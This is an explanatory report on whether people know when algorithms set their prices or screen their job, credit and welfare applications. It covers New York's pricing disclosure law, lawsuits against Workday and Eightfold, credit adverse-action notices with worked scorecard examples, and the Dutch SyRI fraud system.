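People mostly dislike personalised prices when they learn about them. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) surveyed two representative samples of about 1,200 Dutch people each, and a large majority called online price discrimination unfair and wanted it banned. Some pricing methods that companies have used for decades were almost as unpopular, so people probably object to more than the algorithm. Most respondents also thought shops should tell customers when they personalise prices. *Personalised Pricing* (2021), by the same researchers, argued that EU data protection law already required companies to tell customers and ask for their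 consent, and that companies were doing neither. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has explicitly required online sellers to say when they have personalised a price by automated means.

### New York's notice

New York was the first US state to require something similar. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in effect since 10 November 2025, requires sellers to display this sentence beside any price it covers: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Insurers and regulated financial institutions are exempt, according to Mondaq's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is In Effect*. Ride-hailing firms don't need to show the notice for using a passenger's location to calculate a fare from distance and time. The attorney general must give offenders a chance to comply before seeking fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

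A shopper learns from the notice that an algorithm set her price, which she could hardly find out any other way, but she learns almost nothing about how it did so. Ellen would not learn which data the florist used or whether her price was higher or lower than her brother's, and the same notice would appear beside his discount. Yoes fears that the notice will put people off offers that save them money. The National Retail Federation, a trade body, calls the wording "ominous".

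No published studies yet seem to examine whether New Yorkers notice or understand the sentence. The nearest evidence is a laboratory experiment in the OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, where notices did little to help people identify or understand personalised prices. New York's sentence may do better because it is blunter than most and must appear next to the price. But 88% of participants in the advertising experiment could not correctly recall the phrase they had been shown.

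It is also unclear whether the Act would cover a test like Instacart's. The law defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. Assigning a price to an account at random uses the account but no information about its owner. In January 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart to explain its pricing. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, she also suggested that the company's disclosures might not be conspicuous enough.

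The retail federation has challenged the Act as a violation of free speech. A federal court dismissed its lawsuit on 8 October 2025, and the federation appealed to the Second Circuit. In February 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the state. The notice requirement has remained in force throughout.

Legislators have since moved from requiring disclosure to passing bans. The state legislature passed a ban in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, according to Smalley. New York City's council approved its own on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. Under a ban, Ellen would no longer have to understand a notice. The city would still have to find offenders, partly by investigating complaints from customers, who seldom see what others pay.

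## Whether job applicants know that software screened or scored them

Derek Mobley had been looking for work for months when he got a rejection email at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend. He wondered who could be reading applications at that hour and concluded, "This is a bot," according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, which sells personnel software, and every one had turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination.

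Mobley may have been right, but the time of the email is weak evidence. Software almost certainly sent it, but a recruiter could have rejected him on Friday afternoon and left the system to send out the emails overnight. Let s be the share of rejections that software decides, a the share of those that go out at night, and b the share of human rejections that go out at night. The probability that software decided a rejection that arrives at night is then

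s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose software decides 30% of an employer's rejections, and a quarter of those go out at night. If only 5% of human rejections go out at night, there is a 68% chance that software decided a rejection that arrives at night. If the employer queues all its emails, so that a quarter of human rejections also go out at night, the chance is 30%, the same as for a rejection sent at any other time. Applicants don't know how an employer schedules its emails, so they can't tell which case applies.

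Applicants can occasionally detect screening software by changing one detail and applying again. According to a complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman immediately after she entered her real date of birth. The next day she sent an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth and got an interview. iTutorGroup settled the case in 2023 for $365,000. Her method exposed a simple rule about one answer, but it would rarely work against a ranking that depends on the whole résumé and on everyone else who applied.

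### What an applicant can see at each step

Suppose Ellen, the nurse from the opening section, applies to run a hospital ward. Employers combine the following steps differently, and many use only some of them.

| Step | What software may do | What Ellen sees |
|---|---|---|
| Advert delivery | Choose who sees the vacancy | The advert, or nothing |
| Résumé parsing | Copy her résumé into database fields | Often a pre-filled form, with any mistakes |
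| Knock-out questions | Reject anyone who gives a disqualifying answer | The question, but not always which answers disqualify |
| Matching and ranking | Label applications or put them in order | Nothing |
| Tests | Score puzzles, games or questionnaires | The test, but often not her score |
| Video or chatbot interview | Ask questions and sometimes score the answers | The interview, but not necessarily that software scores it |
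| Human review | Show the recruiter a label or rank | An invitation, a rejection or silence |

Software can start selecting candidates before anyone applies. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, ran job adverts on Facebook with the same target audience for each. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Facebook's software produced the difference by estimating who would respond. Women who never saw the lumber adverts received no rejection that might have made them wonder how they had been assessed.

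Knock-out questions are easier to recognise. If the form asks whether an applicant has a nursing licence, she can guess that people who answer no are rejected. She may not realise that a question about her expected salary works the same way.

Ranking is harder to notice because it can exclude people without rejecting them. Suppose Ellen is one of 300 applicants for a hospital ward job. If software ranks her 212th and the recruiter reads only the first 40 applications, the ranking has kept her from being considered. The hospital can still truthfully say that a person made every decision.

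Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Fetch, a Workday tool that finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want for a new vacancy, even though they have not applied for it. People whom Fetch passes over receive no email and, as far as they know, were never candidates.

Applicants are most likely to notice software when it interviews them, and such interviews may be becoming more common. National Law Review's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* cites a survey by LinkedIn, which sells recruiting tools, in which 66% of recruiters planned to use more AI for pre-screening interviews in 2026. If they do, more applicants will know that they have dealt with software. They could still be wrong about whether a chatbot that asks the questions also scores the answers.

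### What applicants say they know

In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in December 2022 and published in April 2023, 61% of US adults said they had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring. Two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, a preference they could act on only if they knew which employers did.

Pew's figures are now dated. ChatGPT was only weeks old when Pew ran its survey, and many people have since used a chatbot to write an application. In early 2025 the consultancy Gartner surveyed 2,918 job candidates, and 52% believed that AI screened their application information. Only 26% trusted AI to evaluate them fairly. The two surveys can't show a trend, because Pew asked the general public what they had heard and Gartner asked job candidates what they believed.

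Gartner's question comes closer to measuring whether applicants know that software was used to assess them, but nobody compared the answers with employers' records. Candidates may say yes after applying only to small firms where the owner reads every application, or say no after software has ranked them three times that month.

### What applicants believe about tracking systems

Employers use software called an applicant tracking system to store job applications and record what happens to each one. A common claim in career advice is that these systems reject 75% of résumés before a human sees them. No published study supports this figure, which career writers usually trace to Preptel, a company that sold help with getting past these systems and closed in 2013.

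Two accurate numbers may make the myth easier to believe. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use tracking software. Workday told a court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform since September 2020. Neither number measures how often software makes the decision, because a recruiter who reads a résumé and clicks "reject" is also using the platform.

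Software does reject some applicants, for example through knock-out questions, and iTutorGroup's system did so too. According to a 2025 court order in Mobley's case, Workday advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website as a way to hire faster.

Many applicants believe that they must repeat the words of the job advert, and they are partly right. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it extracts from the posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If an applicant writes "ran the ward rota" where the posting says "workforce scheduling", a program might miss the connection, although a newer one might well make it. In *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed executives in three countries, and 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified, highly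 skilled candidates who did not match the exact job description.

Copying words from the advert makes less sense when applicants do it to reach a pass mark they mistakenly believe all employers use. Some paste the whole posting into their résumé in white text, hoping that only the software will read it. But the employer may not have turned on a matching tool, and a recruiter who opens the extracted text may see the hidden paragraph.

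Applicants also have beliefs about which traits software scores highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), which reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, found that people who thought AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion, although they had seen no scoring rule that rewarded this. A nurse who did the same might leave out qualities that a ward needs.

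### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 supported his age claim, saying that they too had submitted hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs pointed to quick rejections, including some at hours when few people work.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite others to join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin found that he had made substantial allegations of a common policy, but she did not find that Workday's software discriminates or that it had kept any particular applicant from getting a job.

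She had to define who counts as affected. Under her order, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application without recommending them. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. A "low" match could therefore count even if a human later made the decision. Filtering by a criterion the employer alone chose would not count, because Workday would only be doing what a spreadsheet does.

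Few applicants could tell whether this definition covers their own case. A rejection within two minutes is good evidence that no human read the application, but either an AI score or the employer's own knock-out question could have caused it.

Workday is in a better position to find out. It told the court that it could see which customers had turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up the match an applicant had received. Without that consent, its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it. The answer to Mobley's question about his rejections may therefore be in a database he can't search.

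Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the eventual invitation to join the lawsuit covered people who were at least 40 when they applied through Workday's platform, if they had applied since 24 September 2020. The invitation did not depend on their scores. More than 15,000 people joined.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group of applicants. Bot Mutiny reports that the company argues "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. Workday says the applicants' own declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. If that count is right, fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the features on them, and many of the applicants may have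 wrongly blamed AI for rejections.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This suggests that applicants can't recognise AI screening by its results, but it is poor evidence that the tools make no difference. Suppose a low score halves an applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. Out of every 100 employers, 98 will then reject or ignore her instead of 96, a change she would hardly notice even though she has lost half her interviews.

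These are a defendant's arguments, and the judge has not ruled on them. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports that the plaintiffs have asked the judge to approve a class action covering race, sex and disability as well as age. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

### The suit against Eightfold

Applicants' ignorance makes discrimination harder to prove in Mobley's case, but two job applicants have sued over the secrecy itself in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California on 20 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collects information about people as they apply for jobs online and gives each a "likelihood of success" score, which employers use to rank them. The plaintiffs say that applicants often don't know Eightfold is involved and have no real chance to see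 or dispute the result before it affects them.

They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers reports on people for employment purposes. If Eightfold's scores count as such reports, employers would have to tell applicants and get their permission beforehand, and applicants could correct errors. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but no general rule requires employers to explain a rejection.

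Eightfold disputes the allegations. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs quotes a spokesman as saying that the company uses only information that candidates submit or employers share, and does not "scrape social media". Even if that is true, an applicant may not know that a company she has never heard of scores her résumé. Federal guidance from 2024 supported the plaintiffs' reading of the law, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

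### Notices in New York City

New York City tried to solve this problem with Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must tell candidates beforehand, including what characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another method of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. The employer must also have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results.

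That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these. We therefore can't conclude that almost everyone was breaking the law. Two hospitals could rank Ellen with the same software, and only one would have to tell her.

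The 12 employers that posted notices represent a compliance rate of about 4% if the law covered all 267 employers, and 100% if it covered only those 12. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing notice can't be taken as a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent after receiving one.

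Ellen therefore can't assume that no software will score her just because she sees no notice. She might also misread a notice that does exist. In some of the statements that the students first recorded as notices, the company actually said that it did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

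More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, but these came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public register of the audits.

Enforcement has depended on complaints. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said in September 2024 that it had received none. The following June, its commissioner still reported no significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga, 2025). The low number offers little reassurance, because applicants who don't know that a tool ranked them have no reason to complain that nobody told them.

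Complaining was also difficult. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

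The department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Because all 32 had already published audits, the review could not identify employers that used a tool without disclosing it, whose applicants are most likely to be unaware. The department agreed to handle complaints better but declined to study why it received so few or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

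### The European Union's duty to inform

The EU's AI Act instead defines the systems it covers mainly by their purpose, as Wright and colleagues had recommended for New York. Its list of high-risk uses includes software intended to target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under Article 26(11), an employer that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to it. An employer can't avoid this duty merely by giving the score less weight than the interview.

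The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect that July postponed it to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU depend mainly on data protection law, which requires companies to disclose automated decisions, but generally only when no human is meaningfully involved. In the example of the 300 applicants, a recruiter chose from the 40 she had read, so the hospital could argue that it had nothing to disclose.

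Article 26(11) does not require the employer to tell Ellen her score or rank, so she might learn that software had assessed her but not whether it hurt her chances. It is also unclear how an employer could inform people about targeted adverts, since the people the software excluded never saw the vacancy and the employer may not know who they are.

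## Whether borrowers understand automated credit decisions

When a US lender turns down an application, it must tell the applicant and either state its main reasons or explain that she can ask for them. Ellen is better placed with her car loan than with her job application because the bank's letter, called an adverse action notice, gives some reasons. How much these help her depends on how the bank chose them and how she interprets them.

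### How a credit file becomes a decision

A credit bureau keeps a file on Ellen's borrowing, with her accounts, her balances and any late payments. A scoring program turns the file into a number. Its developers study past borrowers to find which features of a file went with later default, and they usually scale the result so that it rises with the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

score = a + b × ln(odds of repayment)

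Credit scores are often scaled so that every 20-point increase doubles the odds of repayment. Some lenders compare the bureau's score directly with a cut-off. Others enter it into their own model, along with the applicant's income and debts. The score may also determine the interest rate.

To produce a notice, the software ranks the factors by how much each hurt the applicant and prints a stock phrase, or *reason code*, for the worst few. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) puts the maximum at four reasons and quotes examples from the government's sample form, including "length of employment" and "no credit file".

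### A scorecard with three factors

Suppose Ellen's bank uses a very simple scorecard and approves anyone with at least 140 points.

| Factor | Ellen's record | Points earned | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | One late payment last year | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Share of card limit in use | 82% | 25 | 80 | 55 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | | 135 | 240 | 105 |

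If the bank ranks the factors by points lost and states two reasons, Ellen will read that her card balance is too high for her limit and that she has paid late. Both reasons are true, but she won't learn that she missed the 140-point cut-off by only five points. If applicants with 140 points repay at odds of 15 to 1, her odds are 15 × 2^(−5/20), or about 12.6 to 1. The bank therefore expects about 7.3% of applicants with her score to default, compared with 6.3% at the cut-off.

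She also can't learn from the notice what would have been enough to get the loan. She owes $4,100 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Suppose the scorecard gives 35 points instead of 25 to anyone using between 60% and 79% of the limit. If she had paid off $200 before applying, she would have scored 145 and been approved. But she might conclude from the notice that she has to wait for the late payment to age or pay off the whole card.

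The bank also doesn't have to say whether a program or a loan officer made the decision.

The reasons a bank gives for a refusal also depend on how it chooses them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two example methods from the regulator's official commentary. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who just passed. Suppose people who just pass Ellen's scorecard average 60 points for payment history, 35 for card use and 47 for account age. Ellen scores 10 points above that average on payment history, 10 below on card use and 7 below on account age. Under the second method, the second reason on her notice would be her short credit history, and the late payment would no longer be listed.

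### When the factors interact

On a scorecard, each factor adds its points regardless of the other factors. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on another, so a high card balance may not lower every borrower's score by the same amount.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way round this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their method starts with an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time. It records how much each switch raises the predicted risk, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each factor. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons for the refusal.

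Shanklin and colleagues show how this can produce an unhelpful notice. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Credit history and card use average only 2 each, because whichever is switched second gets the full 4. A notice that lists two reasons will therefore give delinquency and enquiries.

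If the applicant is 3.5 over the lender's limit, neither correcting the delinquency nor removing the enquiries would be enough on its own to get her approved. Correcting the card use would be enough, because it removes 4. If the bureau had recorded her card balance wrongly, she would have no reason to check the entry that led to her rejection.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this example but fail in others. A model might apply a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would identify neither as a reason for it. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, and the commentary does not require lenders to use any particular method or to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

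*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports a similar problem in consumer credit data, where standard explanation methods can highlight features that applicants can't change, or that wouldn't alter the outcome if they did. A lender could avoid some of this by naming a change that would be enough to alter the decision, such as the $200 repayment. But changing one feature can change another. If Ellen moved to another hospital for higher pay, she would also have less time with her current employer, which lenders may count against her.

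### What borrowers understand

Most surveys ask about credit scores in general. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of 1,578 US consumers. Most respondents understood the basics of credit reporting but were less sure of details such as how long information stays in a file. The survey predates banks and apps showing many customers their scores for free.

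Seeing their credit score seems to give borrowers a more accurate idea of it. In an experiment with more than 400,000 US student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) emailed some of them to say that they could view their FICO score, the most widely used US credit score. In a follow-up survey, those who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores. But a borrower who is refused a loan can't tell why from the score alone, since the bank may use its own model and not disclose its cut-off.

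There are few studies of the notices themselves. A good study would show refused applicants their own notices and ask who or what made the decision, which entry in their file mattered most, and what they could change. Researchers have mainly worked on generating reasons instead. For *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), crowdworkers wrote explanations of loan refusals, and the researchers sorted 2,432 of them into 60 reasons. They also reworded explanations to sound more sympathetic. The dataset contains possible explanations but no evidence on whether borrowers understand them.

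Experiments with imaginary loans come closer to testing understanding, although most measure what people think of an explanation. Binns and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory study with 19 people and online experiments with 325 and 65, using several kinds of automated decision, including a loan refusal. Some explanations showed how much each factor had counted, some described what change would have altered the result, and others compared the person with similar cases or with a demographic group. The style of explanation affected how just people found the decisions mainly when the same person saw several styles, whereas a borrower normally sees only one.

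In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants chose the more useful of two "even if" explanations. In one scenario, a bank had refused a loan of $14,318 to Cora, aged 57. In the first version, the bank told her that it would have refused even if she had asked for only $1,397. In the second, it added that this was because of her age. As the paper's subtitle indicates, people preferred the more elaborate explanations. They might prefer them without understanding the decision any better, but in Cora's case the added reason matters because without it she might apply again for less money, and she would not know to ask whether the bank could lawfully use her age, a use that US law restricts.

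The UK's Financial Conduct Authority came closer to testing comprehension with an online experiment in which people judged hypothetical credit decisions, some of which contained errors. The kind of explanation people received affected how well they could judge the decisions, but the effect varied with the type of error, so an explanation that helps someone spot incorrect data may not help them spot a bad rule.

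The evidence is too limited to estimate what share of refused borrowers understand why the lender refused them. There is stronger evidence that an accurate notice can still leave out information a borrower needs to respond.

### The US rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Two laws govern what Ellen receives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through Regulation B, entitles her to the principal reasons for the decision. Congress added this requirement in 1976, partly because lenders who have to explain their decisions might discriminate less, and partly so that applicants could learn where they fell short.

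If the bank used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell Ellen that she has the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The bank must also give her any credit score it used and the main factors that affected the score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, issued two circulars on how the notice duty applies to complex models. Its position has since changed:

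| Rule or guidance | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice duties in both Acts | Principal reasons, and rights concerning credit reports | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 | A complex model does not excuse a lender from giving reasons | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Circular 2023-03 | Lenders may not tick sample reasons that are inaccurate or too vague | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| "Effects test" in Regulation B | A neutral rule could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group | Removed July 2026, under challenge in court |

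In the first circular, the bureau warned that a lender might break the law just by using a model too complex for the lender to explain its refusals, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). In the second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to rely on the sample form's checklist if it did not include the actual reasons.

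The bureau withdrew both, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the guidance in the meantime. But NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out that the statutes, the regulation and its official commentary did not change. The commentary still requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually considered. A bank whose model is hard to interpret has the same duty to Ellen as before, though it has less reason to expect enforcement by the CFPB.

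The 2026 amendments to Regulation B also did not change the notices. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the bureau concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not prohibit practices merely because of their effects on protected groups. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that claims based on such effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and that state laws are unaffected. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026.

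Individual notices were never a good way to detect discrimination that is visible only when groups of applicants are compared. A woman who was denied credit might read in her notice that her rental history counted against her, but she couldn't tell from it that the same factor excluded far more women than men.

Her rights over that rental history also depend on where the bank got it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a credit bureau supplied it, she can get a copy and dispute mistakes under the credit reporting law. She does not necessarily have the same rights if the bank collected the record directly from her, even though the notice could give the same reason in both cases.

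### The explanation owed in the European Union

EU data protection law gives people special rights when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, so it can be unclear which of them made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, told a refused loan applicant her score but not the weights used to calculate it, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

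The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU (2023)) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) summarises. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the judges considered who could best explain the result. If only the bank's decision counted, the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which produced the score, could say that it hadn't decided anything. The ruling doesn't fully settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision.

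The court addressed what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, later gave her a score and other information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

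An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the authorities in Vienna decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. A second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores produced by the same rule so she could check the result.

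The CJEU instead held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The company has to make clear which of her data it used and how. It might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome, which in Ellen's case would mean telling her about the $200.

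Companies can't refuse to explain a credit decision just by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. This can be slow. More than five years after the first ruling in her case, CK had a clearer statement of her right, but the Austrian court still had to apply it because, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes, the Court of Justice does not settle the dispute itself.

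The right in CK's case also depends on the borrower asking for an explanation. A revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer if it based its assessment on automated processing, and she can ask for an explanation and a human review. This would tell European borrowers what Ellen's notice leaves out about who decided. (Credit scoring is also among the high-risk uses covered by the AI Act's postponed duty to inform.)

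### People who never receive a notice

All these explanations follow a decision on an application, but software can select borrowers before they apply. A US lender can ask a credit bureau for a list of people who meet certain criteria and send them offers. Ellen's brother might receive a credit card offer while she gets nothing. The bank doesn't have to tell her why, because she never applied. To suspect that she had been passed over, she would have to notice that no offer had come, and even then the letter might have been lost in the post.

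Websites can do the same with adverts and lists of recommended loans. The CFPB issued a circular warning comparison sites and similar firms about steering people towards products that paid the site more, but withdrew it in 2025. Regulation B prohibits lenders from discouraging people, on grounds such as race or sex, from applying. Since July 2026, this prohibition has covered only spoken or written statements "directed at" applicants or prospective applicants, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*. If software never shows someone an advert, they have not received a statement.

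People who get worse prices may be even less likely to notice. Suppose that before either has applied, the bank's website offers Ellen a card at 29% interest and her brother one at 19%. If she applies for that card and gets it, the bank has approved what she asked for and has no refusal to explain. The credit reporting law requires a notice when a lender uses a credit report to set materially worse terms, but lenders can usually avoid identifying those borrowers by giving every applicant their score and some general information about it. Ellen would then know her score but not that it had raised her interest rate by ten percentage points.

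## People profiled by welfare and fraud detection systems without knowing it

SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, included a register of people it had flagged as worth investigating. People could ask whether they were in it, but the law didn't require officials to notify them, so they would have had to suspect they were listed before asking. Job applicants and borrowers at least know they have applied for something, but a welfare agency may examine a claimant years after she applied, and if the software clears her, she may never learn she was under suspicion.

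### How a risk model picks out a claimant

Suppose Ellen's brother receives a housing benefit. The benefit office has his application, the tax authority knows his earnings, and the city knows who is registered at his address. None of these records looks odd alone, so fraud detection usually starts by combining them.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI profiled people. Several agencies would ask the social affairs minister to run a project. Up to the ruling, every project had covered an area that officials regarded as a problem neighbourhood. A foundation linked the agencies' files, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a list of risk indicators. Each indicator was worth points, with more for rarer circumstances, and the software marked everyone whose total reached a cut-off. The foundation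 then restored their names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided who deserved a closer look. The minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on each person the analysts selected.

In an example with invented numbers, Ellen's brother gets 6 points because a second adult is registered at his address and 5 because his savings have jumped. His total of 11 is above the cut-off of 10, so the software flags him. But the second adult may be a lodger he has declared to another office, and the extra savings may be an inheritance.

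Other systems replace the list of points with a statistical model, trained on past investigations, that identifies claimants who resemble people who broke the rules. An agency may then investigate, hold back a payment or, in the most automated schemes, send a debt notice straight away.

### Why most of the people a model flags may be innocent

Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit and 1% of them, or 1,000, commit fraud. A model flags 80% of the fraudsters and only 5% of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but it means that the model flags 800 fraudsters and 4,950 innocent people. If p is the share who commit fraud, d the share of fraudsters whom the model flags, and f the share of innocent people whom it flags, then the innocent share of those flagged is

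f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp) = 0.0495 / 0.0575 ≈ 86%

With a higher cut-off, most of the people flagged are still innocent. If the model flags 1% of innocent claimants and 40% of fraudsters, 990 of the 1,390 people it flags are innocent (71%), and the agency misses 600 fraudsters.

The agency could still defend the original model. If it picked 5,750 people at random, it would find about 58 fraudsters, and the model finds roughly 14 times as many. The model is a good way to use investigators' time, even though most of the people it suspects have done nothing wrong. A flag therefore does little harm if it leads to a fair check, but a great deal if officials treat it as a finding of fraud.

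False alarms also affect whether people know they are suspects. If the agency has enough staff to investigate only 1,000 of the 5,750, the other 4,750 will not hear that they were suspects.

### The Netherlands: SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Residents were unlikely to notice a SyRI project. The government had to announce each one in its official gazette. It had also drafted a letter that cities could send to residents beforehand. No law required cities to send it, though The Hague District Court notes that one Rotterdam project used it. People whom the software cleared heard nothing, and their data had to be destroyed within weeks. People with a risk report would find out if an agency investigated them, but agencies did not always do so, and the report could then stay in the register for two years without their knowledge.

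Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the court struck down the legislation behind SyRI as a breach of the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data and did not object to risk profiles as such. But the state had kept the indicators and the model secret even from the judges, so they could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. They held that this secrecy meant people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. They also saw a risk that the system would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and outsiders could not check whether it did. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

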